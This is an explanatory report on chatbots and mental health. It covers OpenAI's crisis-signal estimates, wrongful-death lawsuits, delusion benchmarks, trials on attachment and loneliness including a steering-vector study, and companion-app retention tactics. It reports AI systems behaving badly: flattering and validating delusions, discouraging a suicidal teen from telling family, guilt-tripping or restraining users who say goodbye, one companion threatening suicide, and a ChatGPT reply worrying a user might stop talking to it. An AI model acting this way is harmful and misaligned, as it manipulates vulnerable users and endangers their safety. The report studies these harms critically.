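| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added together. OpenAI published the figures in October 2025 and warned that they might change substantially as its methods and users changed.

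The estimate of 560,000 people is based on what users wrote, not on what ChatGPT replied, so it doesn't measure how many became psychotic, got worse or got better because of ChatGPT. Many would have been ill without it. The estimate is compatible with ChatGPT having worsened the condition of 1% of them, or 5,600 people, and also with 20%, or 112,000.

Some of the 560,000 may not be ill. When a condition is rare, even a good detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose 400,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag the same total of 560,000 people, 320,000 correctly and 240,000 incorrectly, and miss 80,000 who did show signs. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives but did not give error rates in its announcement.

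According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI analysed the conversations after it had released GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusions. In spring 2025, when the more flattering versions of GPT-4o were in use, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The October figures therefore do not measure how common such signs were when the best-known cases occurred.

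### What have the courts decided?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had signed up for ChatGPT to get help with schoolwork, and in March he began talking to it about suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family, and that its final messages included instructions for a method. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. They allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

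The rulings reported so far are procedural. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), on the petition to coordinate them, lists the Raine case. In August a judge approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

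A federal judge has also refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. None of these rulings decided whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October 2026. The attorneys general present ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, which may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death.

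### How do newer models do on crisis tests?

OpenAI reports large gains on its own tests. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated graders rated 92% of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as meeting its standards, compared with 27% for the August version. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies about mental health and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm.

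OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental-health tests around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This makes the older versions look worse than they would on a random sample, and the error rates do not describe ordinary conversations. Outside experts also found GPT-5 safer. But Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab tested GPT-5, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since improved this detection.

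*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, usually from a 20-message passage, and had GPT-5.1 judge the model's reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of tests. The chatbots' original replies had shown it in 86.2%, but the researchers had picked those passages because they contained harmful replies. A fairer baseline is GPT-4o, which showed it in 50.3% of the same tests.

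Other companies' models varied widely, and one version of Grok 4.20 still showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of tests. Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4-mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 on delusions, and giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference. The improvement since GPT-4o probably came more from post-training than from greater ability. If so, developers could keep making such improvements even while model capabilities plateau.

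Long conversations remain a weakness. In the study, adding 350 earlier messages to the context raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it says users in that test ask for instructions. Refusing such a request is easier than noticing that a user needs help after hundreds of friendly messages.

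## Do people become emotionally dependent on assistants, and does it harm them?

Most people who confide in an assistant never come near a crisis, but they may come to need it more than they would like. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible heightened attachment, which covers only people whose messages reveal it. To study milder dependence, researchers have to follow ordinary users for weeks and decide exactly what to ask them.

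### Liking, wanting and needing

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. For example, a smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day but hardly enjoy it.

Attachment is a bond with a particular person or thing. It is often healthy, and people notice it most when they miss what they are attached to. Emotional dependence goes further, because the person comes to need the assistant for comfort. Addiction is a clinical term for losing control over an activity and continuing it despite serious harm.

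The retired novelist could show any of these. If he enjoys his mornings with the assistant, he likes them. If he no longer enjoys the conversations much but still reaches for his tablet as soon as he wakes, he wants them more than he likes them. Missing the assistant during an outage would be attachment, and having stopped confiding in anyone else would be a sign of dependence. It would begin to look like addiction only if he had tried to cut down, failed, and was missing medical appointments to keep talking. A rating he gives after a pleasant chat is evidence of liking but almost no evidence about the rest.

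### Setting the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful experiment on this question, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking, behaviour by an AI that invites a personal bond, such as claiming to have feelings, disclosing things about itself and appearing invested in the user. They wanted to vary this behaviour by degrees, as a drug trial varies a dose.

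They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues built about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained a single list of numbers, v. Adding v at a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it makes that reply less likely:

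steered numbers = original numbers + λ × v

λ (lambda) is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its warmest and most personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

The study steered the model rather than using a simpler system prompt because participants could have undone a prompt by asking for a different tone. When simulated users tried this, models that relied on prompts shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the model to be steadily more relationship-seeking under stronger steering, but no less coherent.

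The steering also changed the model's sycophancy score, which rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The warmer versions were probably more flattering too, so the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated government policy. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned versions and topics within each study but did not randomly assign people between the studies, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker evidence.

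### What changed over four weeks

Participants rated how engaging the AI was after each conversation, from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. The researchers fixed the number of sessions, so the ratings measure how much people enjoyed the AI, not how much they would have chosen to use it.

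Attachment grew over the same weeks. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

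Participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, even though they grew sadder about stopping. Their sense of being understood fell fastest with the warmer versions, although these still scored 10 points higher on average. In a good friendship the early excitement also fades, but people usually feel better understood over time.

A month with a relationship-seeking version also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100. A single session had no detectable effect on this a month later. People who had the warmer versions rated their AI 14 points more like a friend and less like a tool. They also became slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious.

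Most of these effects were strongest at a moderate dose (+0.5), where people found the AI most engaging, were most attached to it and were most interested in future companionship. At the full dose they liked it less and were less attached, perhaps because effusive talk about feelings from a program makes people uneasy. A developer who trains on approval would therefore tend to settle on a moderately warm version, which is also the one people become most attached to.

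Since people can misjudge their own feelings, Kirk and colleagues also tested their behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. So some of the goodbyes were probably politeness. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

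The researchers then looked at each person's trends over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, the pattern expected if dependence were forming. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fell into this group. When the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so small changes counted the same as large ones, and the 23% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

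### How warm are today's assistants?

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They gave each model 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of 0.28, a little over half the dose at which attachment peaked.

In one of their other tests, a full unit of dose added about 2.4 points to the score. At that rate, 0.95 points a year equals about 0.4 units of dose a year, and the median model would reach the peak in roughly seven months. This extrapolation is crude because the two tests used different prompts. Developers can also reverse the trend, as OpenAI partly did when it made GPT-5 less validating than GPT-4o, but a plateau in capabilities would not stop it by itself.

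The trend matters beyond companion apps. A third of the trial's participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and general-purpose assistants were by far the most common choice.

### Did it make anyone better or worse off?

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and neither was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial would probably have detected any effect that wasn't tiny. People felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking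 version, by 2.5 points out of 100 compared with a relationship-avoiding one, but that benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the final scores.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved, while those who discussed their feelings had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. It would be a little surprising if debating policy with a chatbot improved emotional health, though, and differences between the two samples may explain part of the gap.

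### Why do heavy users fare worse?

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial in 2025, with 981 people. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to discuss different types of topics. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

However, participants chose how long to talk, and those who talked longer did worse on all four measures. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* quotes the study as linking heavier daily use to "higher loneliness, dependence, and problematic use, and lower socialization".

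Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so a link between long conversations and bad outcomes doesn't show that the conversations caused them. Suppose 100 participants are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, 100 others score 30, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If 75 of the lonely people and 25 of the others become heavy users, the heavy users will average 52.5 and the light users 37.5, a gap of 15 points.

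Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, which would remove the gap in this example, but it is harder to adjust for what happens later. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, they may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and a survey from before the trial would not predict either change. Random assignment prevents this problem when researchers compare the versions they assigned, but not when they compare people who chose different amounts of use.

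The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If four weeks of using ChatGPT had raised or lowered loneliness by the same small amount in every group, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

### Relief in fifteen minutes

The best evidence that chatbots help with loneliness comes from short conversations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which some participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, while others talked to a person, watched YouTube or did nothing. All answered a short standard questionnaire on loneliness before and after. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness, and only talking to a person reduced it as much.

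The bot's manner seems to have mattered. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a deliberately useless bot had no effect, a helpful but unsympathetic one had a small effect, and a helpful, empathetic and upbeat one had the largest. People also felt relief when they talked to the friendly bot for 15 minutes a day over a week.

These results are strong evidence of relief in the moment. They are much weaker evidence that people become less lonely in general, since the researchers asked participants soon after a pleasant conversation, and 15 minutes of doing nothing is easy to improve on. Assignment to a person or a chatbot also wasn't perfectly random, because the researchers moved anyone they could not pair within a minute to a chatbot that posed as a human.

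### A stranger, a diary or ordinary life

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer test that Li, Folk and colleagues ran with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, some students texted daily with another, randomly chosen first-year student. Others texted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

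Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% among those who texted Sam or kept the journal, according to 404 Media. Conversations with Sam improved students' mood afterward more than journaling did, but this didn't lead to a lasting drop in loneliness.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic words can't explain the result. Li suggests that people also need to give support. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and a chatbot has no problems of its own that they could help with. A fellow student can also suggest meeting in person. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details to stay in touch.

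The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory beforehand, which gave them an advantage unrelated to texting. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with, and a university is full of possible friends. Li and colleagues say the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial with 183 people, also found no overall effect on social health from using the companion app Replika compared with playing word games.

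The least favourable result comes from the largest trial. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some of their French adult participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and low mood and reduced life satisfaction, and the people asked to have them also ate more dinners alone.

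Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the study had 12,365 participants, split evenly between two groups, and that those who talked to AI spent less time with friends and family, though they rated the conversations as pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding or reinforce grievances and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out.

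This trial compares confiding in an assistant with ordinary life, so it is more relevant than the others to someone deciding whether to confide in one. It is still a working paper. With about 6,000 people in each group, even a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so consistently worse results do not mean that the harm was large. Participants also knew which group they were in, and their feelings about the task may have influenced the results, although this is a less likely explanation for the extra dinners they ate alone. People who would never have chosen to discuss their feelings with a machine may also get less from it than people who do.

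### A year of surveys

Month-long trials may miss slower changes. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. Every four months, they asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26% to 30% had used them this way.

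People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and increased chatbot use predicted greater isolation four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small. Repeated surveys are better evidence than a single survey because they show which change came first, but a third factor can still cause both changes. For example, someone whose friends are drifting away might turn to a chatbot in spring and not feel the full isolation until summer.

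The second link appeared when Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. The link from poor connection to later chatbot use did appear on the broader measure. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots than to the idea that chatbots make them lonely. But fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

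### Does it matter how much people confide?

How people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025, later published in Nature Human Behaviour) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it more intensively reported higher well-being overall. But those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

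Stanford (2026) notes in its account of the study that opening up usually goes with feeling better in human relationships. Zhang suspects that opening up to chatbots lacks this benefit because they cannot share anything personal in return, and calls AI companionship a "social snack". This explanation is plausible and agrees with Li's view of why Sam didn't help. But the survey questioned people only once, and those with the most painful things to disclose are likely to be the least happy already. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also somewhat more likely to use the app mainly for companionship and to disclose more.

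It is also hard to say who uses a chatbot for companionship, so findings about "companionship users" cover very different people depending on a study's definition. 11.8% of the users chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship, though some of these were role-play that the user may have regarded as fiction.

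### How can it help tonight and not next month?

Most of these results are compatible, because the studies covered different periods and compared chatbots with different things. Using a chatbot can relieve loneliness more than doing nothing for 15 minutes, yet help no more over two weeks than keeping a diary. It can also help less than talking to a person would.

An assistant can make someone less lonely after each conversation but slightly lonelier over time. In an invented example, a woman talks to her assistant every evening for four weeks. Each conversation makes her 3 points less lonely on some scale, but the effect is gone by morning. A phone call to a friend would make her only 2 points less lonely that evening, but 0.1 points of that would last. If the assistant replaces three calls over the month, she ends it 0.3 points lonelier than she would have been. Researchers who questioned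 her after every conversation would have recorded an improvement all 28 times.

This could explain the French results if chatbots often replace people, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Fréget and colleagues found that participants spent less time with others, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change in a three-week trial of a flattering assistant. The declining appeal that Kirk and colleagues measured could also contribute, because people who enjoy the conversations less each week get less relief to offset anything they lose.

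In the example, a woman with nobody to call would lose nothing and still have better evenings. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC that chatbots might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, such a result could partly reflect other changes in their lives, but it suggests the average effect on French adults or Canadian students may not apply to isolated older people.

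### Is it addiction?

The evidence does not yet support calling heavy chatbot use an addiction in the clinical sense, though journalists and some researchers use the language of addiction. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder as a behavioural addiction, which it defines by impaired control, giving gaming priority over other parts of life, and continuing despite harm, normally for at least a year. A four-week trial is too short to establish an equivalent condition for assistants, and none of the trials here tried to.

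Even attachment is hard to establish from the available measures. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the main evidence is how strongly participants agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. People can be sad at the end of a holiday or an evening class without being dependent on it. Some of the sadness in the last week may also have been about the study ending rather than losing the AI, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

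The pattern also differs from addiction to drugs. Kirk and colleagues point out that larger doses of a drug usually produce stronger dependence, whereas the highest level of warmth put their participants off. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite damage to health or livelihood, and in the trial a month of relationship-seeking AI did no measurable damage. They think "displacement" may be a better description, meaning that use takes time from something healthier. People also use the word "addicted" loosely about themselves. In a survey that Kirk and colleagues cite, half of Americans said they were addicted to their phones.

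The sceptical case is weaker for the people most at risk. General samples include few of them, and ethical researchers withdraw or support participants who are clearly suffering. Some users whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed described becoming dependent, and those accounts deserve some weight. Finding no evidence of addiction after four weeks is also weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for three years.

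Calling ordinary comfort an addiction could shame a lonely person out of something that helps. But if regulators acted only on proven addiction, they would miss milder dependence that users regret. Current evidence suggests that relationship-seeking increases attachment, and that for a minority this may develop into emotional dependence, though nobody has measured how often.

Researchers could measure emotional dependence more directly with the method Allcott and colleagues used for social media. They could offer regular assistant users a tool that limits emotional conversations, then see who accepts it, who pays to keep it, and who feels better after using it for a month.

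## How do companion apps keep users attached?

Kirk and colleagues controlled both how warm the AI was and how often people talked to it in their trial. Companion app makers control only the warmth, but their income depends on how much people use the app. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, and many struggle to keep users for long, so their makers have a reason to encourage attachment.

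### Delaying the goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot data. The share was higher in longer conversations. The software can detect from a goodbye that the user is about to leave, a signal that is not available to a social media feed.

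The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages, so no real users took part. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two researchers judged whether the app's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The replies did 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. These five figures average 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never pressured the user to stay.

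The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person was randomly assigned to receive either a polite farewell or one of five lines taken from the apps. In another experiment, 1,137 Americans read an exchange with an invented app that included one of the same five lines or a neutral reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

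| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity: it wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: it complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise: the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
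| Guilt: it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five lines kept people longer, but not because people expected to enjoy staying. The curiosity line worked by making people wonder what came next. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after each of the five lines, as people wrote back to object. One person whose companion had role-played grabbing their arm asked, "Are you threatening me?" In three-quarters of 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the lines, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

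The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because a polite farewell gives people nothing to reply to. The experiment did not test a friendly question, which might also have kept them talking. Participants were also following a pop-up instruction to leave. The sixfold increase in time amounts to only 82 seconds. If 12% of conversations contain a goodbye, that adds about ten seconds to the average conversation.

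The curiosity line kept people longest and made them no more inclined to quit. A company that tested all five and kept the most effective would choose it, even if nobody there set out to manipulate anyone. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It is a fixed sentence that a programmer could have written into a chatbot decades ago, so a plateau in AI capabilities would not make it less effective.

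### Claiming to need the user, and to understand them best

Some companions express needs throughout the relationship, not only at the end of a chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI as young adults. They recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and wrote directly to some people who had posted about their experiences. Only six of the 16 had ended the relationship. People with dramatic stories may have been more likely to take part, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often.

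One woman told her companion on the app Maoxiang every morning that she loved him. He then repeatedly asked whether she meant it, and each time she wrote back to swear that she did. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that expressions of need like these make leaving harder because the user both loses a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need care. This is plausible, but the farewell experiment found no sign that guilt kept people talking, though 15 minutes with a companion may be too short for guilt to have that effect.

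Other companions claim to understand the user better than anyone else. When another woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion on the app BIMOBIMO told her they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to support her even if other people did not understand her. Someone who believes this has less reason to confide in her parents and more reason to open the app. Some companions discourage human contact less directly. When a Replika user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion encouraged her, but added that she always had it until then.

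### Checking in after an absence

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The researchers listed more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulating relationships and let users customise the character. One researcher followed a script in each app, first without paying and then as a subscriber, and the team recorded every screen. They also reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours away.

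All five apps encouraged regular visits, for example by sending messages that expressed worry about the user's absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Three apps gave a daily reward in their own currency. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, so visits can also earn money directly.

Check-ins can also compete with the people in a user's life. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her human boyfriend in another city, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person rather than with it.

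### Charging for intimacy

Companion apps also charge for romantic and sexual features. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that basic conversation on Replika was free, while a $19.99 monthly subscription let users make the character a partner or spouse and engage in sexual role-play. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

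Other apps offer users something personal before asking for money. Paradot notified a researcher that it was creating memories, but showed a subscription offer when the researcher tried to read them. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, and higher levels can unlock more "intimacy". On BIMOBIMO, a participant in Chen and Hiniker's study used up her free daily messages winning back her companion after a quarrel, so she had to pay to continue.

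Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the maker at the user's expense. That total depends partly on judgement, and the researchers disagreed about 23 of the patterns. They tested the apps only as new users, so they could not see how an app treats someone after a year. They also thought the apps' text and images fell far short of the best available, which suggests that an app does not need a leading model to use these tactics.

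### When the companion changes

Once people are attached, the company can hurt them by changing the product. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed sexual role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had taken part in it now replied, "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. In late March Replika let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

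OpenAI went through something similar in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 of the protest posts, about 27% of which showed emotional attachment to the model. The study concluded that being forced to switch, not attachment alone, drove the protest. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026). Its defenders complained that newer models lacked its emotion and understanding.

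De Freitas and colleagues compared the two episodes in a 2026 study in Nature Human Behaviour. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

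Customers complain after almost any unpopular update, and upset people may have posted more often than contented ones. The researchers therefore also asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. Users expected losing their companion to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet. This suggests that they felt more than annoyance with a product. However, the participants were active Replika users, and ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship they were asked about. The wording of a post also cannot establish a diagnosis.

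*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that people grieve when a companion has changed so much that they no longer recognise it as the same one. If so, a company could change a great deal without causing grief if it left the personality alone, but that wouldn't help when the personality itself needs to change.

### The dilemma for a safer model

The warmth that people missed in GPT-4o came with flattery, and Moore and colleagues identified GPT-4o more often than any other model in the chat logs of people who became deluded. Removing such a model can distress thousands of people at once, including some who rely on it most, but keeping it leaves them exposed. It also lets new users become attached, so the eventual loss will affect more people.

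Announcing a new version in advance does not solve this problem, which arose even though OpenAI had announced GPT-5. Replika responded by keeping the old version for existing users only. The number of people attached to that version can then only fall, but they remain exposed to whatever made it unsafe. This is probably still better than restoring it for everyone, at least where the danger is moderate. It is much harder to defend if the model encourages self-harm.

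The problem will probably recur. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) predicts that new rules protecting vulnerable users will bring more such endings, and reports that no platform has deliberately designed for them. A company that knows a safety fix will cause an outcry also has a commercial reason to delay it.

### Do general assistants do the same?

Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant. When one told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he might stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what concerned it. Another participant's romance began when her assistant, Claude or Gemini, ended an essay by thanking its "human partner" and then asked whether she was willing.

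Two benchmarks test such behaviour more systematically. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four language models on 368 prompts, which three other models wrote based on behaviour described in Reddit posts about companionship. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. When a user said that only the model truly understood them, Google's Gemma said this brightened its day "in a manner of speaking", while Claude encouraged the user to nurture human relationships too. The benchmark counts some follow-up questions as attempts to retain the user, although many such questions are merely polite.

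*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations. A language model played four users, including a recently widowed retiree, who became more attached over as many as 12 turns. Across 800 conversations with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the main AI judge found that six models encouraged attachment significantly more than in ordinary conversations. But a second AI judge reached the opposite conclusion on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons.

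The judges did agree on how the models ranked. Models from the same company behaved similarly regardless of size, and there were larger differences between companies. This suggests that the behaviour depends more on post-training than on ability, so it could persist even if ability plateaus, but developers could also still reduce it.

Both benchmarks measure how a model responds when the user seeks closeness. Neither repeats the farewell test, so they do not show whether general assistants resist a goodbye as often as PolyBuzz does. General assistants clearly respond to users who seek closeness, and Kirk and colleagues found newer models doing so more, but there is much less evidence that they try to keep users from leaving.

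### Did anyone design this?

Developers chose to build the paywalls, relationship levels and daily rewards, but it is less clear why the characters plead with users who say goodbye. A model trained on many love stories may plead because lovers in fiction do. Training on user approval or return visits could strengthen this tendency, and a system prompt could produce the pleading directly. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains the pleas, and whether the apps' designers know how common they are.

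Users also write some of the characters. One woman's Character.AI companion threatened to kill himself if she left, but another user had created him and based him on a mentally ill character in a book. The company may not have intended the threat, but it could have trained its model not to make one. Flourish's record shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading with them to stay. If a company knows that its app pleads with departing users and doesn't change it, the company is choosing to keep that behaviour, however it began.

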